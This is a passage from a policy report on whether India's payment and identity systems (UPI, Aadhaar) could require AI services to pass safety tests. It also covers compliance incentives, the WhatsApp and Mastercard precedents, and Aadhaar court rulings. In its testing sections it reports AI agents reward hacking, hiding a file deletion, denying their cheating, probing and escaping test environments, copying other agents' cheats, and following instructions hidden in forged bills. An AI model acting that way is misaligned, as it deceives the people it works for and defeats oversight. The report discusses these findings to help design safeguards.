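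| The transaction | Consent, spending limit, log entry | The rail's own computers or the customer's bank, at every use | Very firm, but only for what the rail can see |
| The software | The version of the model and its instructions | The hardware or the model's developer, before admission and during use | Firm in a clean room, otherwise dependent on the developer's word |
| Behaviour | How often the system deceives, cheats or causes harm | A testing laboratory, before admission and after changes | An estimate that holds for the conditions of the test |

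Operators already check facts about companies, as UIDAI does when it registers an offline verifier. Insurance could be a useful addition, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. NPCI might require the start-up in Pune to carry a policy that repays customers for mistaken payments, and leave the insurer to judge how likely those are. NPCI would still have to read the exclusions, because a policy that excludes errors by AI systems would be useless here. Incident reporting is harder to verify. NPCI can confirm that the start-up has a reporting procedure, but it can only find out whether the start-up follows the procedure by comparing the reports with customers' complaints.

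An operator can check that a service is ready to comply before granting access, even though it can't yet inspect real transactions. NPCI could have the start-up send dummy payments, some above the customer's limit, and see whether the system blocks those and logs the rest correctly. Once the assistant is live, the same checks apply to every payment.

A hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can identify a version of software. Changing one character of the assistant's instructions changes the hash. The operator could check whether the hash of the version in use matches that of the version that passed the test, relying on attestation where the software runs in a clean room. For a rented model on the developer's own servers, the developer would have to confirm which version answered each request, and NPCI would usually be unable to disprove the developer's claim.

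Requirements about companies, transactions and software suit a rail because most of them have a yes-or-no answer. Two honest checkers will agree, for example, on whether a payment exceeds 5,000 rupees. There is no such answer to whether an assistant pays forged bills too often. The rate depends on how good the forgeries are and how the customer has set up the assistant, and someone has to decide what rate is acceptable.

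### What tests of behaviour have found

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It contains the widest public comparison of cheating by AI agents. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means satisfying the check on a task without doing the task as intended. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

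A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Across 20 models, scores ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of developers' training data.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, found cheating in every model it checked. In its tests, a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden code while following the rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that an automated monitor read the record of each run and may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher. More capable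 models did not cheat consistently more or less than others, which suggests that a start-up can't rely on the newest model to cheat less.

An operator also cannot rely on asking the AI system whether it cheated. The Institute found that models often failed to acknowledge their cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

Testing can also be risky. The Institute once gave a model a task that was impossible because of a configuration error, and the model ran code on an outside server to try to get into the Institute's own testing system. Faisal describes a worse case from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents escaped a supposedly isolated test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A laboratory that tests payment agents would therefore need an isolated copy of the payment system and accounts with no real money.

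### Who decides what counts as cheating?

Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that researchers usually rely on people or AI judges to spot cheating, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes whose use software can detect automatically. The laboratory in Meera's case can similarly check the ledger for payments to the rogue accounts in its forged invoices, without interpreting the assistant's reasoning. A companion chatbot is harder to test because someone has to read its advice and decide whether it was harmful.

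Estimates of how often models cheat can differ widely, even for similar tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 records. With the ordinary instructions, 37.1 per cent of the apparent successes involved cheating. An earlier review by NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in only 0.3 per cent of the logs from a well-known set of hacking tasks. The first figure is a share of apparent successes and the second is a share of all logs, but an official who saw only the second would have thought the problem trivial. NIST cautions that its figures show what its tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

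### A 5 per cent limit on cheating

If NPCI admitted only assistants whose underlying model had a Gray Swan cheating score below 5 per cent, Claude Opus 5.5 would qualify with 4.1 per cent. But according to Faisal, the confidence interval for that score runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the true rate could well be above the limit. Gray Swan would need to run roughly eleven times as many tests to measure the rate to within one percentage point, because uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of tests.

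A low cheating score also doesn't show that a model can resist hidden instructions, which are the main danger for an assistant that pays bills. Gray Swan tests this separately, and the models rank differently. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds. It was lowest for two of Google's Gemini 4 models, at 2.3 and 2.5 per cent, and highest for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 94.3 per cent. But all the Gemini 4 models had cheating scores of 8 per cent or more, so NPCI's limit would exclude the models that best resist hidden instructions.

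A fraudster can make more than 15 attempts, which would raise the chance of at least one success above 2.3 per cent. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a fraudster who made 1,000 would have about an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

These scores also describe models, but NPCI would be admitting products, whose safety depends partly on the deployer's choices. NPCI would therefore have to test the finished assistant. A public ranking of models could only help it decide which assistants to examine most closely.

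Making access depend on a score would also give developers a strong reason to train for the test. InternetUA reports that Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the company's tracker will start a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety. But *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that it is already hard to tell whether training has made models safer or just taught them to game the benchmarks. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Anthropic acknowledges in its safety research.

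The laboratory also needs to be independent. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. In Meera's case, the start-up hired the laboratory that tested it, so a laboratory known for leniency might have attracted more customers. NPCI could avoid this by assigning laboratories to applicants and charging a fixed fee.

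A looser limit would be easier to defend. If NPCI refused models that cheated in more than 40 per cent of runs, it would exclude Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.7, which scored 50.9 per cent, and few people would call that unfair. Scores near the limit would still cause disputes, and a model that cheated in 35 per cent of runs would pass without being safe. The score would rule out the worst models, and tests of the finished product would assess the rest.

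### How a certificate goes stale

A laboratory tests a particular combination of model, instructions and tools. The start-up in Pune invalidated its certificate by switching to a cheaper model, but much smaller changes can have the same effect.

New instructions are the easiest change to make. Kouremetis gave the models increasingly strict warnings against cheating, ending with a list of forbidden behaviour and the threat of automatic failure. The share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more under some of the warnings. Models that continued to cheat also changed their methods, searching the web less and probing the testing system more. If a start-up rewrites its assistant's instructions to make it sound friendlier, the old test result may no longer apply.

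New tools create new opportunities for attackers. Suppose the laboratory tested an assistant that could only read invoices and make payments, and the company then lets it browse the web to compare electricity tariffs. Any web page it visits may contain hidden instructions, a risk the certificate does not cover.

An agent's behaviour also depends on the agents around it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the cheat was labelled "accepted", 94 per cent of them copied it, and 34 per cent still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A laboratory that tests Meera's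 assistant by itself may therefore report a low rate of cheating that no longer holds once the assistant begins sharing information with other agents.

One response is to require new evidence after important changes. According to a summary on the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the AI safety law that Illinois passed in 2026 requires developers to publish a report before they deploy a new or "substantially modified" frontier model (one of the most advanced available). The word "substantially" could exclude some important changes, because a one-line change to an assistant's instructions can matter more than a large software update. But if every change required a full test, a company that updates its product daily could never release it.

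An operator could list the changes that always require a full test, such as a new model, a new tool or a higher spending limit. For smaller changes, the company could run a standard set of forged invoices overnight and send in the results. The software check would help enforce this. If the assistant's hash no longer matched the certified version, NPCI could automatically lower the assistant's spending limit until the new results arrived.

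The operator could also run unannounced tests on services after admitting them. NPCI might open accounts for invented customers, send them forged electricity bills and see which assistants pay.

### One thousand applicants

Any test of behaviour will pass some unsafe services and fail some safe ones. Suppose 1,000 AI services apply to join UPI, and 100 of them are unsafe. A test that catches 80 per cent of the unsafe services and wrongly fails 5 per cent of the safe ones would pass 20 unsafe services and fail 45 safe ones.

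NPCI refuses 80 of the 100 unsafe services and 45 of the 900 safe ones. Unsafe services therefore make up 2.3 per cent of those on UPI (20 of the 875 admitted), instead of the 10 per cent there would be without the test. But more than a third of the 125 refused services are safe, which harms the companies that offer them and the people who would have used them.

These figures are invented, and the results depend heavily on them:

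| What changes | Unsafe services admitted | Safe services refused | Share of refusals that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the case above) | 20 | 45 | 36% |
| A stricter test catches 95% of unsafe services but fails 20% of safe ones | 5 | 180 | 65% |
| A more lenient test catches 60% and fails 1% | 40 | 9 | 13% |
| Only 20 of the 1,000 applicants are unsafe | 4 | 49 | 75% |
| Every applicant may take the original test up to three times | 49 | Almost none | Almost none |

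If unsafe services are rare, most of the services refused access will be safe, even though the test has not become less accurate. A regulator that drives bad companies out of the market will therefore find its test harder to justify.

Retakes almost eliminate wrongful refusals of honest companies, but they also make it easier for unsafe services to pass. If luck alone decides each result, an unsafe service with a 20 per cent chance of passing each attempt has a 49 per cent chance of passing at least one of three. NPCI could reduce this problem by requiring a company to explain what it had fixed before it tried again, or by combining the results of all its attempts.

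NPCI would also have to measure its test's accuracy. It could build assistants with known flaws, submit them to the laboratory under invented company names and count how many passed. This would give a reasonable estimate of how often the test misses familiar flaws, but not flaws nobody has thought of.

The damage unsafe services can do matters more than how many there are. If each of the 20 unsafe services had 1,000 customers and could spend 15,000 rupees a month for each of them, UPI Circle's current cap, the greatest possible loss would be 300 million rupees a month. A starting cap of 2,000 rupees would reduce that to 40 million. A low starting cap would also make wrongly failing a service less harmful, because NPCI could keep a borderline service on that cap instead of refusing it.

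### Evidence an operator could borrow

NPCI and UIDAI would not have to produce all the evidence themselves, because several US states now require AI developers to publish safety information. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the laws in California and New York generally rely on developers' own disclosures, such as risk assessments and incident reports. An operator could read these documents at no cost. They would show whether a developer had a safety plan, but not whether it had followed the plan.

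Illinois goes further by requiring outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027, with annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Auditors must have proven expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflict of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. They assess the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law. A summary of the findings and a redacted report will be public.

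These audits could give NPCI some indirect influence over model developers, because NPCI could require assistants to use models from developers with a recent audit. It would need another way for developers outside the law's scope to qualify, or the requirement would exclude small Indian developers for no good reason.

The audits would provide little information about forged bills, however. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that all three state laws focus on the most severe harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. It adds that the delay until 2028 gives the field time to build the auditing expertise the law requires.

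Cotra thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. She argues that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. This is a strong objection to certifying a frontier model as safe in general, but a weaker one to a narrow test of whether an assistant pays rogue accounts, because the laboratory can count the payments.

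The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be assessed before they go on the market, and in most cases a company may assess its own system. Credit scoring counts as high-risk, but an assistant that pays household bills probably does not. The EU has also postponed these requirements, to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, so an Indian operator has little to borrow from them yet.

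Companies can already get certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An outside auditor checks that the company has assigned responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks and corrects problems. An operator could ask for this certificate much as it asks for a security audit. But the standard sets no maximum error rate, so a well-organised company could hold the certificate and still sell an assistant that pays forged bills.

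Formal standards for behaviour are further off. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute offered to help developers establish good practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". It said it was not seeking to impose requirements.

India's AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025 as a network of universities and other partners, would be well placed to write a test for UPI. A foreign laboratory is unlikely to have electricity bills in Tamil or to know what a genuine bill from a Pune housing society looks like. The institute could also keep its forged bills unpublished and replace them regularly, so that companies could not train their assistants to recognise them.

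## Would AI companies comply or do without access?

An AI company will meet an access condition if access is worth more to it than the cost of complying. That is likely for a service that moves money out of Indian bank accounts or reads bank records. It is much less likely for a general chatbot, which can take card payments instead. Someone who runs a downloaded model on her own computer needs no access. India's experience with payment companies suggests that even very large firms will change their systems to stay in the market, but also that operators hesitate to act against an app that hundreds of millions of people already use.

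### When compliance pays

The company compares what it would earn with access to what it would earn from its next best alternative. That might be another payment method, another source of data, or leaving the country and earning nothing there. It complies if:

profit with access − profit from the best alternative > cost of meeting the standard

The cost includes tests, audits and record-keeping, plus any sales the company loses because the standard makes its product slower or more restricted.

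Two invented companies show how this works, with figures in millions of rupees a year:

| | Lending assistant | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants from the rail | Bank records through an account aggregator | Subscription payments through UPI |
| Profit with access | 60 | 500 |
| Best alternative | Customers upload their bank statements | Customers pay by card |
| Profit from the alternative | 20 | 480 |
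| Value of access | 40 | 20 |
| Cost of meeting the standard | 15 | 50 |
| Decision | Complies | Does without |

The lending company earns much less without the aggregator because some applicants give up before they find their statements, and forged statements lead to bad loans. The chatbot company is far bigger, but access is worth only half as much to it. Complying also costs it more, because a laboratory has more to test in a product that will discuss any topic.

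Either decision could change. If a quarter of the chatbot's profit came from customers who had no card and would leave, access would be worth 125 million rupees and the company would comply. The operator could set a narrower test that cost less than 20 million. A regulator could also remove the alternative. If the RBI stopped lenders from accepting uploaded statements, the lending company would have to comply or close, so it would accept costs of almost 60 million.

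Unsafe products usually cost more to bring up to standard, so the companies that make them are the most likely to do without access. They would then serve their customers through channels where the operator sees even less.

### Which AI services need a rail?

| AI service | Rail it would use | Way round it | Effect of losing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that shops from a customer's bank account | UPI | Cards, or the customer hands over her PIN | Severe |
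| Lending assistant | Account aggregator | Uploaded bank statements | Severe |
| Investment app with an AI adviser | Aadhaar e-KYC | Other identity documents, checked more slowly | Moderate |
| Companion chatbot for adults | Aadhaar app, for age checks | Asking users for their date of birth | Small, unless the law demands a reliable check |
| General chatbot | UPI, for subscriptions | Cards, or advertising instead of fees | Small |
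| Coding assistant sold to companies | None | Not needed | None |
| Open-weight model on a private computer | None | Not needed | None |

The law can make a service more dependent on public digital infrastructure. If Parliament required companion chatbots to verify age reliably, for example, companies would find it much harder to avoid using the Aadhaar app.

It would be difficult to do the same for open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download and run the model. Users can remove much of its safety training, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If NPCI admitted only tested models, a start-up that built a payment assistant on an open-weight model would have to comply, but a fraudster who ran the same model on his own computer to forge electricity bills would not. A bank can freeze the account he needs to receive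 the money, but that is ordinary fraud control and works just as well when a human wrote the bill.

Access conditions therefore suit harms that pass through the rail, such as an agent that overpays or a lender that misuses bank records. They cannot address many of the gravest risks. Someone who wants help with a weapon or a computer virus needs only an answer from the model, which does not have to involve a payment or identity check. The same is true of propaganda and fake videos. Access conditions also cannot address damage that a model causes while its developer is still testing it, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

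### The order to store payment data in India

RBI's *Storage of Payment System Data* (April 2018) gave payment system operators six months to store all their payment data only in India, where supervisors could inspect it. An outside auditor had to confirm compliance. As an AI safety standard would, the order forced foreign technology companies to make changes deep inside their own systems.

WhatsApp had begun a trial of UPI payments two months earlier, limited to one million users. According to the December 2020 *Counter Affidavit on Behalf of the Reserve Bank of India*, the RBI found in 2019 that WhatsApp was still keeping some payment data abroad for too long. It told NPCI not to allow a full launch until WhatsApp fully complied. In January 2020, NPCI asked the RBI to approve the launch based on WhatsApp's promise to fix three of the five remaining problems by the end of May. The RBI replied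 that NPCI had to apply its own framework and ensure that WhatsApp met the other requirements. WhatsApp's auditor, Deloitte, certified the last three fixes by June.

NPCI finally admitted WhatsApp on 5 November 2020, with a limit of 20 million users (NPCI, 2020). It raised the limit to 100 million in 2022, according to Outlook Money, and removed it on 31 December 2024 (NPCI, *WhatsApp Pay Can Now Extend UPI Services To All Users in India*, 2024). By then WhatsApp had more than 500 million users in India but a very small share of UPI payments. The delay was probably one reason for the small share. Srivastava's *WhatsApp Pay's tussle with India* reported at the time that Google Pay and Amazon Pay had been expanding aggressively while WhatsApp waited.

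Google received gentler treatment. Its app was already running on UPI when the RBI issued the order, and NPCI did not report it as fully compliant until January 2020, 15 months after the deadline. The RBI told the court it had contemplated "no disruptive action" against companies already serving the public. Amazon, which had not yet launched on UPI, had to comply before it could do so. The order was thus a condition of entry for newcomers, while companies already on UPI could keep operating as they worked towards compliance.

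The RBI became stricter with the card networks in 2021, when it barred American Express and Diners Club from taking new Indian customers from 1 May, according to PYMNTS's *RBI Tells Mastercard To Stop Onboarding New Card Customers In India*. It imposed the same ban on Mastercard from 22 July. RBI's *Reserve Bank of India takes supervisory action on Mastercard Asia / Pacific* (2021) said that the company had failed to comply despite "adequate opportunities" and that existing cardholders would not be affected. The RBI lifted the ban in June 2022 after finding Mastercard's compliance satisfactory, according to its *Reserve Bank of India lifts the business restrictions imposed on Mastercard* (2022).

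The ban came almost three years after the deadline but achieved its aim in under eleven months. A freeze on new customers costs a company more the longer it lasts, while existing customers' cards keep working. NPCI could use the same penalty against an AI company that missed an audit. It would be the wrong penalty for an assistant that was paying forged bills, because existing customers would keep losing money.

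### The 30 per cent cap

On the day it admitted WhatsApp, NPCI announced that no outside app could handle more than 30 per cent of UPI payments, measured over three months. NPCI's *Guidelines on volume cap for Third Party App Providers (TPAPs) in UPI* (2020) presented the cap as a way to address risks to the system. Under the *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2021), an app receives a warning when its share reaches 25 per cent and another above 27. Above 30, it must stop signing up new customers unless NPCI grants an exemption, normally for up to six months. Existing customers can still use it to pay.

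NPCI has yet to enforce the cap against the two apps that exceed it. It first gave them until the end of 2022, then extended the deadline by two years in its *Guidelines on volume cap for Third Party App Providers (TPAPs) in UPI* (2022). Inc42's *NPCI Extends Deadline For 30% Market Cap On UPI Apps Till 2026* reports a later extension to 31 December 2026.

At the end of November 2026, NPCI had not decided what to do about that deadline. People aware of the matter expected a third extension, probably shorter than the first two, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline* (2026). In October, PhonePe handled 45.1 per cent of UPI payments and Google Pay 31.9 per cent. Their combined share had fallen to 77 per cent from 85.1 per cent two years earlier, though the cap was not in force.

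NPCI has been waiting for a merchant fee that would give smaller apps money to attract customers. In October it said the fee, which would apply only to large payments, would not begin until after Diwali, according to VCCircle's *India postpones UPI payment fee rollout until after Diwali* (2026). The fee had still not begun by the end of November.

Even a strict freeze on sign-ups would lower PhonePe's share slowly. If PhonePe's customers kept making the same number of payments, total UPI payments would have to grow by half before PhonePe's share fell to 30 per cent. IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026) reports that the number of UPI payments in November was 21 per cent higher than a year earlier. At that rate, the fall would take about two years, and longer if PhonePe's existing customers started paying more often.

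### Why the storage order held and the cap did not

WhatsApp and Mastercard could comply by changing where they kept data, and could then keep growing. PhonePe can comply only by giving up a third of its share of UPI, which would require customers to pay through other apps and can't be achieved through engineering. In terms of the compliance condition, the cap costs PhonePe much of the profit that makes access to UPI worth having.

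Both penalties stop new sign-ups, but they would affect the public differently. When the RBI barred Mastercard from adding customers, banks could still issue new cards on Visa or RuPay. The cap would stop PhonePe and Google Pay from adding users at the same time, and newcomers to UPI would have to choose among apps that together now handle less than a quarter of its payments.

The bodies that made the rules also have different powers and aims. The RBI issued the storage order under a statute and could punish a payment company directly. NPCI set the cap in a circular that it can amend at any time, and it wants UPI to grow. *India's payments chief says AI will drive UPI* (Stan, 2026) reports that NPCI's chief executive, Dilip Asbe, hopes AI will help raise UPI to a billion payments a day. An operator with that goal may be reluctant to reject a popular AI agent that fails a test. With only two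 cases, it is hard to say which of these differences mattered most.

PhonePe's founders say the cap is unnecessary. One of them, Rahul Chari, told Business Standard that UPI apps are completely substitutable and that the risk of relying on a few of them is "a solved engineering problem". If customers can switch easily, the cap matters less, but NPCI would also do less harm by suspending PhonePe.

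### How scale helps and hinders the operator

UPI's size gives NPCI considerable leverage over a company that wants to join, because an AI agent without UPI cannot pay most Indian shops in the way they expect. Monthly UPI payments rose from 24.51 billion in August 2026 to 25.47 billion in October. In the first half of the year, UPI accounted for 86.7 per cent of India's payment transactions, IANS reports.

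But the leverage shrinks as a company grows on the system. PhonePe handled about 11.5 billion payments in October, or 370 million a day. If NPCI suspended the app overnight, customers across the country would be unable to pay at tills and shops would lose sales. Cutting PhonePe's share of payments to 30 per cent at once would mean moving about 3.8 billion payments a month to other apps. PhonePe knows this, so a threat to cut it off is hard to believe.

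The best time to set conditions for AI agents is therefore before they have many users. NPCI has not yet launched its planned register, the UAP, so it is in a stronger position now than it will be in five years. It could also raise limits in stages, as it did with WhatsApp. An agent might be limited to 100,000 customers at first and allowed a million only after passing a harder test. Its developer would then have something to gain from passing each new test until NPCI removed the last limit.

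### Trade law and American pressure

A foreign government might object that a safety test is a disguised trade barrier. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, a country that has committed to opening a sector must generally treat foreign suppliers no less favourably than its own. Even identical rules can breach this obligation if they give domestic firms a competitive advantage. The storage order could have drawn that complaint because it required the most from companies whose computers were abroad.

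An AI test would be open to challenge under the agreement if only laboratories in India could run it, or if a foreign developer had to hand over its model to get a certificate. The agreement makes exceptions for privacy, safety and the stability of the financial system. India could probably defend a test if it published the test, applied it equally to Indian and foreign companies, and let qualified laboratories abroad run it using sample bills supplied by NPCI.

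India's own trade pacts offer little guidance. George and Kishore (2026), in *Digital gaps to fill in trade pacts*, find that the pacts cover digital trade only thinly, and say that even the one with Britain, which took effect in July 2026, leaves vital issues unclear.

Political pressure could matter more than the law. India and the United States announced a trade deal in February 2026 but had not finalised it by September, according to Hindustan Times' *India-US trade deal to be finalised once 'preferential rate' is offered* (2026). The Week's *The last mile home* (2026) reports that the talks have covered local data storage rules and the regulation of online platforms. In November, a US trade team also had AI and data security on its agenda in India, though an Indian official said its discussions were separate from the formal negotiations, according to Business Standard's *AI, data safety,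 intellectual property issues on US trade team agenda* (2026).

In August, the Indian think tank GTRI urged the government not to change its policies on UPI, India's digital payment system, under American pressure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Must Defend UPI Model, Reject Policy Shifts Under US Pressure* (2026). GTRI issued the warning as the lower house of Parliament passed a bill to allow charges on UPI payments, Rediff's *Why India Must Resist US Pressure On UPI Policies* (2026) reports.

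None of this shows that the US government would oppose a safety test for AI agents. But many of the affected companies would be American, including OpenAI, which has already tried out UPI payments in ChatGPT. India could more easily resist their complaints if it had published the test early and made Indian companies pass it too. The RBI's experience is encouraging, since it kept its restrictions on Mastercard, another American company, until Mastercard complied.

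### Card networks, app stores and cloud providers

A government could attach conditions to AI at other points. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains why some of these points confer so much power. Networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting where everyone else already is. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut off those who depend on it. One of its examples is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international transfers, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012.

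On this account, UPI is a powerful hub for Indian payments but a minor one for AI, because most AI services can work without it. Other hubs cover more of the AI industry, though each misses some services.

Card networks could reach a chatbot company that prefers cards to UPI. They have enforced rules about conduct that had little to do with the payment itself. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub after reports that the site hosted videos of abuse, and within days Pornhub removed millions of videos from unverified uploaders. Mastercard then announced that banks would have to ensure that adult sites documented the consent of everyone shown. It worked through the banks that connect merchants to its network, much as NPCI works through sponsoring banks. A card network could similarly require AI companies to have a safety certificate, but it would have no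 leverage over a free service.

Apple and Google review apps before listing them in their app stores and can remove them later, so they could impose conditions on free chatbots as well as paid ones. But the model usually runs on the AI company's servers, so the company can change it the day after the review. Users can also open the chatbot in a web browser without going through the app store.

**Cloud providers.** Cloud companies rent out the data centres that many developers need to train and run large models. A provider can shut down a chatbot by withdrawing its computers, whereas NPCI can stop only the chatbot's payments. Providers can also act before a model has any customers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained certain powerful models. However, a provider may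 see how much computing power a customer uses without knowing what the model will do. It also has no control over a developer with its own data centre or a small model on a private computer.

India would have trouble using these hubs because the largest companies at each are American. It can regulate their business inside its borders, as it did with Mastercard, but it cannot decide which models a data centre in Oregon runs. UPI and Aadhaar reach fewer AI services, but India can set their terms without another government's help.

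Farrell and Newman also point out that those who fear being cut off look for alternatives. UPI and RuPay already make India less dependent on the American card networks. If the conditions for using UPI became too burdensome, AI companies would have the same reason to steer their customers towards cards.

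## What limits have courts set on mandatory digital identity?

Courts in India, Jamaica and Kenya have accepted national identity systems in principle, but have blocked rules that had no proper basis in law, collected too much data or protected it badly. They have concentrated on what governments may force people to do, because a person who needs food rations may have no choice about using a system like Aadhaar. A rule that AI services must pass a safety audit before using Aadhaar would be easier to defend, because it puts the burden on companies, which can often do without Aadhaar.

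### The 2017 privacy judgment

In 2012 K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, asked India's Supreme Court to stop Aadhaar, arguing that it invaded privacy. The government answered that the constitution, which never mentions privacy, did not protect it as a fundamental right. Nine judges considered that question separately from the rest of the case and ruled unanimously in August 2017 that privacy is a fundamental right, mainly as part of the right to life and personal liberty.

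The state can still limit privacy if it meets certain requirements. LegalFly's *Case Summary Puttaswamy v Union of India* lists three from the lead judgment by Justice D. Y. Chandrachud and a fourth that Justice Kaul added:

1. A law must authorise the measure. An official instruction or policy is not enough.
2. The measure must have a legitimate aim.
3. It must be proportionate to that aim.
4. There must be procedural guarantees against abuse.

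Proportionality leaves the most room for argument. The Leap Blog (2017) argued that a majority of the nine judges had adopted the European standard, but that judges would apply it more or less strictly depending on the interests at stake. A year later, the court specified that a measure must be suited to its aim, that there must be no less restrictive alternative that works equally well, and that the harm to the person must not outweigh the benefit.

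### What the court allowed in 2018

In *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018), the Supreme Court of India applied this test to Aadhaar itself. Five judges sat, and Justice A. K. Sikri wrote for a majority of three:

| Use of Aadhaar | Majority's decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare benefits | The state may insist on it | It helps benefits reach the right people and uses little data |
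| Income tax numbers | The state may insist on it | An Act of Parliament requires the link, in order to remove duplicate tax numbers |
| Checks by private companies under a contract | Unconstitutional | A contract is not a law, and companies could exploit people's data |
| Bank accounts | Unconstitutional | Freezing the accounts of people who did not link them was disproportionate |
| Phone numbers | Unconstitutional | The telecoms department had ordered the link in a circular, with no law behind it |
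| School admission | Schools may not insist on it | Children aged 6 to 14 have a right to education |
| Archiving records of checks for five years | Unconstitutional | Six months is long enough, unless a court or a pending dispute needs the records |

All five judges rejected the contract-based checks and the phone rule. Justice Ashok Bhushan, who agreed with the majority on most points, would have kept the bank rule because customers had to give their number only once.

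The majority accepted that Aadhaar is in effect compulsory for anyone who needs welfare. It weighed poor people's privacy against their own interest in food and shelter, and found the balance fair because UIDAI collects so little data. UIDAI does not learn where or why a check takes place, and the law forbids merging the separate databases. The majority also limited compulsory use to welfare schemes funded by the central government, which excludes earned pensions.

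The majority gave a weaker answer to people whose fingerprints fail to scan. UIDAI claimed its biometrics were 99.76 per cent accurate, and the majority reasoned that shelving Aadhaar would hurt the 99.76 per cent of people for whom it worked. But India distributed subsidised food before Aadhaar existed, so most of those people would still have received some without it. A failure rate of 0.24 per cent would affect 240,000 people in every 100 million.

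### Justice Chandrachud's dissent

Chandrachud would have struck down the whole programme. He objected first to how Parliament passed the Act. The government had presented it as a money bill, a bill on tax and spending that the upper house cannot block. Chandrachud pointed out that the Act also created an identity number usable for any purpose, a new authority and a list of crimes.

He also thought the programme failed the privacy test, because the state had not shown that a less intrusive way of identifying people would not work. Once many organisations store the same Aadhaar number, anyone with access to their records can use it to link them and build a profile of that person's life. Biometric matching makes mistakes, and he wrote that people's rights "cannot be made to depend on algorithms or probabilities". UIDAI both ran the system and handled complaints about it, with no independent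 regulator overseeing it.

He would have barred the government from using the data for a year, then ordered it destroyed unless Parliament had by then passed a law that met the test. His dissent had no legal force in India, but judges in Jamaica soon relied on it.

### The amendment of 2019 and later cases

In March 2019, six months after the judgment, the government issued an ordinance that let private companies use Aadhaar again. People could voluntarily use it to open bank accounts and get phone connections. Parliament turned the ordinance into an Act in July. S. G. Vombatkere, a retired army officer, and Bezwada Wilson, a human rights activist, challenged the ordinance. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Aadhaar Ordinance*, they argue that the change exposes people to surveillance by companies as well as the state, and lets companies profit from personal information that belongs to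 the individual. They also object to offline verification, which most AI services would use.

In 2018 the majority rejected contract-based checks because no law authorised them and because they allowed commercial exploitation of people's identity data. Parliament has since authorised them, which answers the first objection but does little about the second. The dispute is about which objection was decisive. The court asked the government to respond to Vombatkere's challenge in 2019, but the case was still pending in October 2025. Meanwhile private use has grown, most recently under the 2025 rules. If Vombatkere wins, an AI access condition that relies on the amended Act could lose its legal basis.

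Critics also asked the court to reconsider the 2018 judgment. Their hopes rose in November 2019, when five judges in an unrelated case doubted that judgment's reasoning on money bills, as ThePrint reports. But in January 2021 the court dismissed the review petitions by four votes to one, with Chandrachud again dissenting.

The cases that reached the court in 2026 concerned who may get an Aadhaar number and what it proves, and neither would settle what private companies may do. In May the court said that restricting new cards to citizens up to the age of six, as one petition requested, would need legislation, according to PTI's *Reliefs sought in plea concerning Aadhaar require legislative intervention, says SC* (2026). In June it asked the central and state governments to respond to a petition that would stop people from using Aadhaar as proof of citizenship or address (News On AIR's *SC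 seeks responses from Centre, States on plea* (2026)).

### Jamaica: enrol or face prosecution

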